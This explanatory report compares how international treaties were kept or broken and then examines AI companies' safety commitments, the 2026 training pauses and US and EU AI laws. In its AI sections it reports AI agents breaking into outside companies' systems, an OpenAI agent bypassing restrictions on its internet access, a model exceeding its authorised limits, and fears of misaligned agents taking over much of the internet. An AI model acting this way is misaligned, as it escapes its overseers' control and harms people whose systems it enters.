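Whaling countries set a limit on the total catch but did not divide it among themselves. From 1946 the International Whaling Commission capped the Antarctic catch at about 16,000 "blue whale units" a year, with one blue whale counting as much as two fin whales or six sei whales. Every fleet drew on the same total, so the whalers bought more and faster boats and raced one another, as the halibut crews had. Crews could also keep killing rare blue whales as long as the combined catch stayed within the limit. A country that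 disliked a decision could exempt itself by objecting within 90 days.

Norway and the Netherlands left the commission in 1959 in a dispute over quotas. The main whaling countries agreed on national shares only in 1962, when too few whales were left for the shares to be worth much.

Each whaling country appointed the inspectors on its own factory ships, which let the Soviet Union hide illegal catches. Between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere and reported about 2,700. Soviet biologists revealed the real figures in the 1990s. The fleets had no shareholders, but their crews earned bonuses for exceeding state production targets, and they sometimes threw much of the carcass away. Illegal catches fell sharply after 1972, when the whaling countries began putting observers on one another's ships.

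### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production, and they soon decided to phase it out. According to *Lessons for COP30*, countries have now phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

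*Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of one of Barrett's books, gives his reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success. The health benefits were huge and the costs to rich countries were modest. Richer members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, and the treaty included the threat of trade sanctions. Barrett expected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases to fail because it lacked most of these advantages.

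Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs, or many products containing them, with non-members. Without this rule, factories could have moved to non-member countries and kept selling to everyone else. The rule also changes whether a country benefits from joining. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) explain Barrett's model of this effect.

Suppose there are 100 countries. Each would save 20 by continuing to use CFCs, after subtracting the harm to itself, and trade with each other country is worth 1. The agreement bans trade between members and non-members. If 40 others have joined, joining costs a country the saving of 20 and trade worth 59, a total of 79, while staying out costs it 40. If 70 others have joined, joining costs 20 + 29 = 49, and staying out costs 70. Joining is the better choice once at least 60 others have joined, so the trade rule turns a prisoner's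 dilemma into an assurance game.

Almost every country joined, but this doesn't prove that they feared the trade ban. Many poorer countries joined after 1990, when the richer members created the fund to help them. The United States hardly faced a dilemma, since a government study found that it would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The largest producer, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to profit from selling the substitutes.

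Barrett (1998) argues that it is harder to stop countries from staying outside an international agreement and enjoying its benefits than to get members to comply. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that when a problem involves a great many countries, cooperation lasts only if the gains from it are small. The Montreal Protocol is an exception because it gave countries other reasons to join.

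Some members cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Measurements of the air in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Researchers did not need permission to enter Chinese factories because the gas had drifted across the border. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

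### Warships, nuclear bombs and germs

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of enormous battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of these ships and build almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty fixed the relative size of the battle fleets, with Japan allowed three tons for every five that Britain or the United States had.

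The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Coe and Vaynman quote British, French and American officials who doubted that anyone could hide one. Small breaches of the weight limit on ships were harder to spot, but they mattered less.

Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory that built airliners could soon switch to bombers. Britain objected to inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France, which relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, might then have stopped believing it.

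The treaty restrained competition in battleships but moved some of it to smaller ships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies began building them up to that size. A second treaty in 1930 extended the limits for the three largest navies. But many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits ended in 1936 because Japan had openly chosen to race, not because of secret cheating.

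The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, sets stricter rules for some members than for others. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons if they promised to negotiate disarmament. The rest gave up the right to build any, in exchange for help with nuclear power. International inspectors check that these states don't divert nuclear fuel to bombs.

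Inspectors concentrate on fuel because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few. Assembling a bomb is a much smaller operation, and Coe and Vaynman point out that it could happen on any of a country's military bases. Checking for it would mean opening many more secret sites to inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect software such as cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons.

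In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or more nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, but his fear is a poor guide to how many there would have been without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Simply comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because states that never wanted a bomb had little reason not to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating each state's willingness to accept the treaty's limits from its record of joining other treaties, then comparing states that seemed equally willing. Those that had ratified the NPT were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

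This is better evidence than a simple count of members, though a government's record of joining treaties can't reflect every reason it might want a bomb. The superpowers also put pressure on their allies. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on its protection, to abandon their weapons programmes. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to preserve their joint dominance over other countries. That would help explain why two enemies worked together on a treaty that kept others from getting the bomb.

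India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq was a member but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. At the time, inspectors normally visited only the sites a government had declared. Many members have since accepted wider inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only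 in 1992. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Negotiators spent several years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Its officials said that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biological defences but still miss a determined cheat. A few people in an ordinary laboratory can grow anthrax, so inspectors would need broad access and would still learn very little. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 article, says that new or stronger obligations are unlikely to win general agreement in the present political climate.

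### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The two sides exchanged data and inspected each other's bases up to 18 times a year. In 2021 they extended the treaty unconditionally for five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that some experts had wanted a shorter extension to press Russia into talks on weapons the treaty didn't cover.

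The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States had already left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. China, which had never been part of either treaty, has been building up its arsenal. Fujimoto and Benz note that the United States expects to face two major nuclear rivals by 2030. A limit that suits two countries of similar strength may suit neither once a third is catching up.

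Inspection methods had worked for years before the politics changed. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says that experts are right to pay much attention to checking compliance but also need to ask what would make rivals resume serious talks.

The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986. Arms control can't explain the whole decline, since the Cold War ended during the same period. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) makes the more modest claim that verified agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse, with help from good luck.

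### What Britain paid to suppress the slave trade

Britain carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country in the late eighteenth century. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, when it was still profitable, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year and that about 5,000 British people died in it. Most of the cost came from British sugar colonies losing business to Cuba and Brazil, which kept buying slaves, and from British consumers paying more for sugar, rather than from naval spending.

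Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that Britain's sugar colonies were doing well in 1807, when Britain gave up the slave trade. Some historians had argued that it did so because the colonies were in decline. Kaufmann and Pape explain the decision by domestic politics. Evangelicals and other religious reformers thought that slavery was a sin for which God would punish Britain. They were a minority, but the main parties were often so evenly matched in Parliament that each needed their support. Most of them cared less about equality with Africans than about the moral state of their own country.

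Britain used money and force to get other countries to end the slave trade. It paid Spain £400,000 in 1817 to accept a treaty against the trade, and signed treaties with several countries that let its navy search their ships. Portugal and Brazil signed agreements but did little to enforce them, so Parliament authorised the navy to seize their slave ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to attack slavers. Brazil passed an effective ban that year, and within a few years its slave imports had almost stopped. The United States refused to let Britain search its ships until 1862, so slave traders flew American flags to avoid being searched.

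After 1807 the Royal Navy freed about 150,000 people, while slave traders shipped roughly three million more across the Atlantic. Britain also undermined its own campaign when Parliament began removing the extra duty on foreign sugar in 1846, which increased demand for slave-grown sugar.

This case shows that a country can accept a large loss to restrain a profitable trade, even before its rivals agree to stop. But Britain needed six decades, even though it was the richest country in the world, had by far the strongest navy, and was mostly forcing weaker countries to comply.

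### Which features the lasting agreements shared

| Agreement | Reason to keep it | How others could check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur seals, 1911 | A share of the skins taken on land | Ships and skins were easy to spot | Lasted 30 years, and the herd recovered |
| Whaling limits, 1946 | Little, since all fleets shared one total | Each country inspected its own ships until 1972 | Whale populations collapsed |
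| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Health, the fund, and trade with members | Trade records and air samples | Still in force |
| Naval limits, 1922 | Savings on battleships | Spies and newspapers | Japan left after 14 years |
| NPT, 1968 | Civil nuclear help, and neighbours without bombs | International inspectors | Still in force, with nine nuclear powers |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | A belief that the weapons were of little use | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
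| New START, 2010 | A limit on the other side's weapons | Satellites and inspections | Expired in 2026 |

The two agreements that members secretly broke on the largest scale were also the hardest for outsiders to monitor. Members could check compliance with the naval limits and New START fairly well, but both agreements still ended because a government no longer liked the terms. Good monitoring therefore seems to prevent large-scale cheating but not to make governments want to stay in an agreement.

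The fur seal treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the NPT all compensated the countries that had to give something up. Japan got seal skins, India got money for new refrigerator factories, and South Korea got American protection and nuclear power stations. Japan received no such compensation for accepting a smaller navy. The fur seal treaty and the Montreal Protocol also made it unprofitable to stay outside.

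The Montreal Protocol has also lasted because its members can tighten it. They have added to the list of controlled chemicals several times, including some of the original substitutes. By contrast, the naval powers took eight years to close the gap in their rules on cruisers.

A small membership seems to matter less than Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest. Four countries saved the fur seals, but nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol and the NPT, and New START had only two members. These cases fit better with the review's finding that transparency alone made no difference. Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody will act on it, and several of the treaties that lasted were backed by penalties.

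Seven well-known cases can't establish a list like this. Even four features that an agreement either has or lacks can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. Someone who chose seven other treaties might produce a different list. Historians also know how each treaty turned out, which makes it easy to find a flaw in every one that failed.

States may also make their strongest agreements on the problems that are easiest to solve. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that most countries comply with most treaties because the treaties require little that they wouldn't do anyway. The fur seal treaty completely banned hunting at sea, but by 1911 so few seals were left that it was hardly worth the voyage. In 1894, the crews would have had to give up nearly 62,000 skins a year in exchange for a 15% share of the land catch, which would have been about 2,400 skins.

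## How AI companies have behaved under voluntary commitments

States may comply with a treaty mainly because it requires little of them, and companies may keep their promises for the same reason. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to look for dangerous abilities in new models, protect the models from theft, help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, and report what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House arranged no inspections and set no penalties.

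### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to people who find flaws in its systems. It answers them using what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores.

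The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on three questions about this. The companies earned about eight of 48 possible points, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitments. It may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all. A high score is also weak evidence that the commitments worked, because a company may have done the same things without them. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that had joined Responsible Care with others that had not, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies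 that had signed the commitments.

The first version was also narrower than it seemed. It covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company had promised nothing about a new model that merely matched its rivals'.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining what dangers each company would test for and what it would do if it found them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks published by December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

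These scores are low partly because the other industries have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| What the company will do about a danger | 21% | 54% |
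| How it looks for dangers | 16% | 47% |
| How it measures them and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in the first row, where a company could improve without any scientific advance, for example by appointing a senior executive responsible for risk or having its internal auditors check safety decisions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

Many companies write in their frameworks that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and they define the danger that would lead to it with words like "severe". If such a company keeps developing, nobody can show that it broke its own rules. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents promised, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

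### Promises with an exit

Several companies measure their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself a similar option if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and to announce the change.

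Anthropic's reasoning was the same as in Tan's cancellation effect, and it fails if each careless company adds to the danger. If two companies both have such a clause, one lapse can let both relax their standards, and the second would do so without breaking its own policy. But a company that promised to stay careful whatever its rivals did might simply abandon the promise when it became expensive.

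Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong's model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

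The new policy relies heavily on published reports about risk, so its value depends on how frank and careful they are. The February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported this conclusion, though METR did not find that the risk was high.

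In its next report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

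METR later said that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. A company that sets its own threshold and measures itself against it has an obvious reason to understate the result.

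### The pauses of 2026

Although Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was already holding back its Mythos models, which it had in February 2026 but did not make generally available until June. In the meantime it offered them to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In a reply that thezvi reprints, Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this.

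The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Its signatories had no power to slow their companies directly, and signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. But AI companies compete fiercely for skilled researchers, so executives have reason to listen to them. Amodei linked to the statement in September and took the name of his own plan from it.

That summer, after its agents had broken into outside companies, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Axios reported the pause on 18 August. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

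Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations, and the company paused some of its riskier training and security tests for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that it had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine that the pauses were a good start but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

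On 12 September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's runaway agents had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also backed the call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

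Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay endorsing pacing. It also completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. These actions were consistent with the essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, but they show that endorsing pacing commits a company to very little.

An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days later.

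OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Rivals were still releasing models, though outsiders could not see how much OpenAI's own research had slowed.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident led to the decision, and that Amodei would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

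Anthropic said it was using the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve its models' alignment. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. We can't tell from that number how many of the problems were serious or how many remain.

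Anthropic continued smaller-scale work during the delay. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this would recover part of the lost time but far from all of it, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. The delay may therefore set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. It cost the company little revenue that year, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 had gone on sale on 9 November and the next model would not have been ready for some time.

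Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Its researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so the amount of lost work depends on how much the new one would have sped them up. With a 20% speedup, they would lose just under three days' work at the old speed.

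*Same Song, New Ticker*, by the software writer behind Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see the day pretraining starts, that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research, and that nobody is known to be checking the 14 days. He found one piece of outside support for the delay in Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, where the company had already told investors that it would put off pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so he believes that Anthropic did move something.

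OpenAI's essay of the same day called for limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It now publishes its own perplexity figures over time, although they could help competitors.

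This could help companies compare their progress, but perplexity depends on the text used and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. The essay sets no numerical limit, and Altman called it "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit yearly growth in frontier capability, but no such agreement followed in the next three and a half years.

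### What independent evaluators saw

METR has conducted the only close outside study of the pace of work inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff from mid-August to late October. It concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, or plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

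Anthropic's capabilities were growing unusually fast while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. The review ended before the November delay was due to begin, so it can't show whether the delay made a difference. It also measured only Anthropic's actual pace and didn't estimate how fast the company would have moved without any of its precautions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they remained free to publish their main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and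 would show other companies how to go faster.

His second reason is a real difficulty for pacing. Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse inspectors who might learn too much about their defences, and AI companies have similar worries about their research methods. METR's review is a partial solution, since outsiders can see the evidence in private and publish only a verdict, but the public then has to trust them. METR takes no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

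The review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September. Anthropic says it has begun working with them. thezvi welcomes this but says neither company is giving evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei's case for competing at the frontier depends on a "race to the top", in which other companies copy a leader's good practices because recruits, customers and journalists reward those practices. The history of safety frameworks partly supports him. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, hoping to put pressure on its competitors, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise.

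AI companies seem to have copied the idea of a framework from one another much more than its contents. The median framework scored 18%, but one that combined the best practices would score 54%. Anthropic earned 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company earned nothing. The promise made in Seoul also gave companies a reason to publish a framework, so we can't credit all 12 to Anthropic's example.

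Weak practices can spread too. OpenAI published its clause about careless rivals six months after Anthropic published a similar one. This doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, since both companies faced the same pressure.

The evidence on hiring is Amodei's own experience of telling recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. thezvi thinks this usually does good, but worries that candidates may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. A better test would compare what companies did before and after losing candidates over a particular practice, but no company has published such records.

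Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block some harmless questions from biologists, and Amodei says competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser restrictions. In these cases customers reward the less cautious company because the filter inconveniences them, while the harm from a biological weapon would fall mostly on other people.

thezvi's main objection is still that Anthropic's example speeds up the race for capability too. Anthropic itself commented after the White House accord in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's November essay concedes that good practices can also spread from a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. thezvi concludes that the extra influence isn't worth the extra speed, since he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

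Nobody has measured how much faster OpenAI or Google moves because of Anthropic, so the two effects are hard to weigh. Holding back a product does not necessarily prevent a race. In the summer of 2022, for example, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The world may have gained a few months, a small benefit for that cost.

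### Why the companies paused

OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed incidents, as did Anthropic's in August. A company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers has reasons to stop whether or not it worries about the future of humanity. It needs to find out what went wrong and limit its liability, because carrying on unchanged would look careless to a court if the same thing happened again. Commercial interest explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra even more easily, since few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

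The November delay is harder to explain in this way because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Sceptics point to the stock market instead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed confidential plans to sell shares. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, after raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. Its share price rose 15.9% that day.

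The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic released models or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to one or the other. An index provider also added the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The October prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so investors who had read it learned little new about its cost from the announcement. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before the listing, so the share sale is more likely to have affected the publicity than the decision, if it affected either.

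Holding back Mythos is better evidence of conscience, because Amodei says the company lost part of its lead by doing so. The AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin had criticised Anthropic for, among other things, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up research, and dropping its promise to pause. Amodei replied with a list of the company's sacrifices, which included holding back Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. He said that the spending Calvin listed was ordinary business and predated his call for pacing, but admitted that the company could have handled some other matters better. thezvi accepts that many of Anthropic's choices were sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations compelled several of them.

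Each motive would lead a company to pause in different circumstances. A company that pauses because of incidents will resume once it has fixed the fault, and one worried about liability will do only what a court would consider reasonable. A company protecting its share price will be cautious while investors like caution. To identify conscience as the motive, we would need to see a company slow down when it had no recent incident, had no share sale coming up, and was behind its rivals. None of the pauses of 2026 met all three conditions.

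## Laws, antitrust and government agreements on AI

A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again when its reasons change. A law could hold it to a slower pace whatever its motives, but as of December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that limits how fast a company may make its AI more capable. The laws in force mostly require developers to describe their precautions and report accidents, though the European Commission can also order a dangerous model off the market.

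### What the laws in force require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document how they built each model and publish a summary of its training data. Companies have extra duties for the most powerful models, normally those trained using more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on a few of the largest developers.

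| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same companies as in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
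| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | A state emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general can sue |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the EU's largest fine would be $1.5 billion. California's would be $1 million per violation, which the company takes in every 11 minutes. If breaking a rule brought a model to market even a day earlier, a $1 million fine would hardly matter to the company, although a public lawsuit might.

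SB 53 makes companies' promises more binding, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and the dispute was over how to read an ambiguous sentence in the framework. A company can avoid such disputes by promising less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. He also doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that a company such as Meta couldn't easily game.

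New York's legislature voted to bar developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban, so the law that takes effect in January mainly requires disclosure. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits, which make it harder for a developer to be the only judge of whether it follows its own rules.

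The European Commission has the strongest power of these authorities, since it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since August, and the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A company could keep its best model in its own laboratory and use it to build the next one. California requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from such internal use, but doesn't require them to stop using models this way.

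### The fight over state laws

The blogger lockestep1776 argues in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that Congress should set one national standard because a company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. A developer covered by both California's and New York's laws will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, so New York legislators have in effect set the rule for a California company. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says conflicting rules are hardest on small firms. His group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

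Supporters of state laws reply that states acted because Congress had not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants Congress to deal with catastrophic risks and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. He objects to blocking state rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

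In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States* (2025) predicted that a patchwork of state rules would survive unless Congress acted.

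Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to assess the risk that their AI systems discriminated against people. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before any court had ruled, the state gave way and replaced the law with one that mainly requires disclosure and record-keeping. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules override laws like the one Colorado had repealed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the FTC has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

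The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The sponsors' June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers. That month 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter opposing the draft. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing this restriction with a federal minimum, which would let stricter state laws stand.

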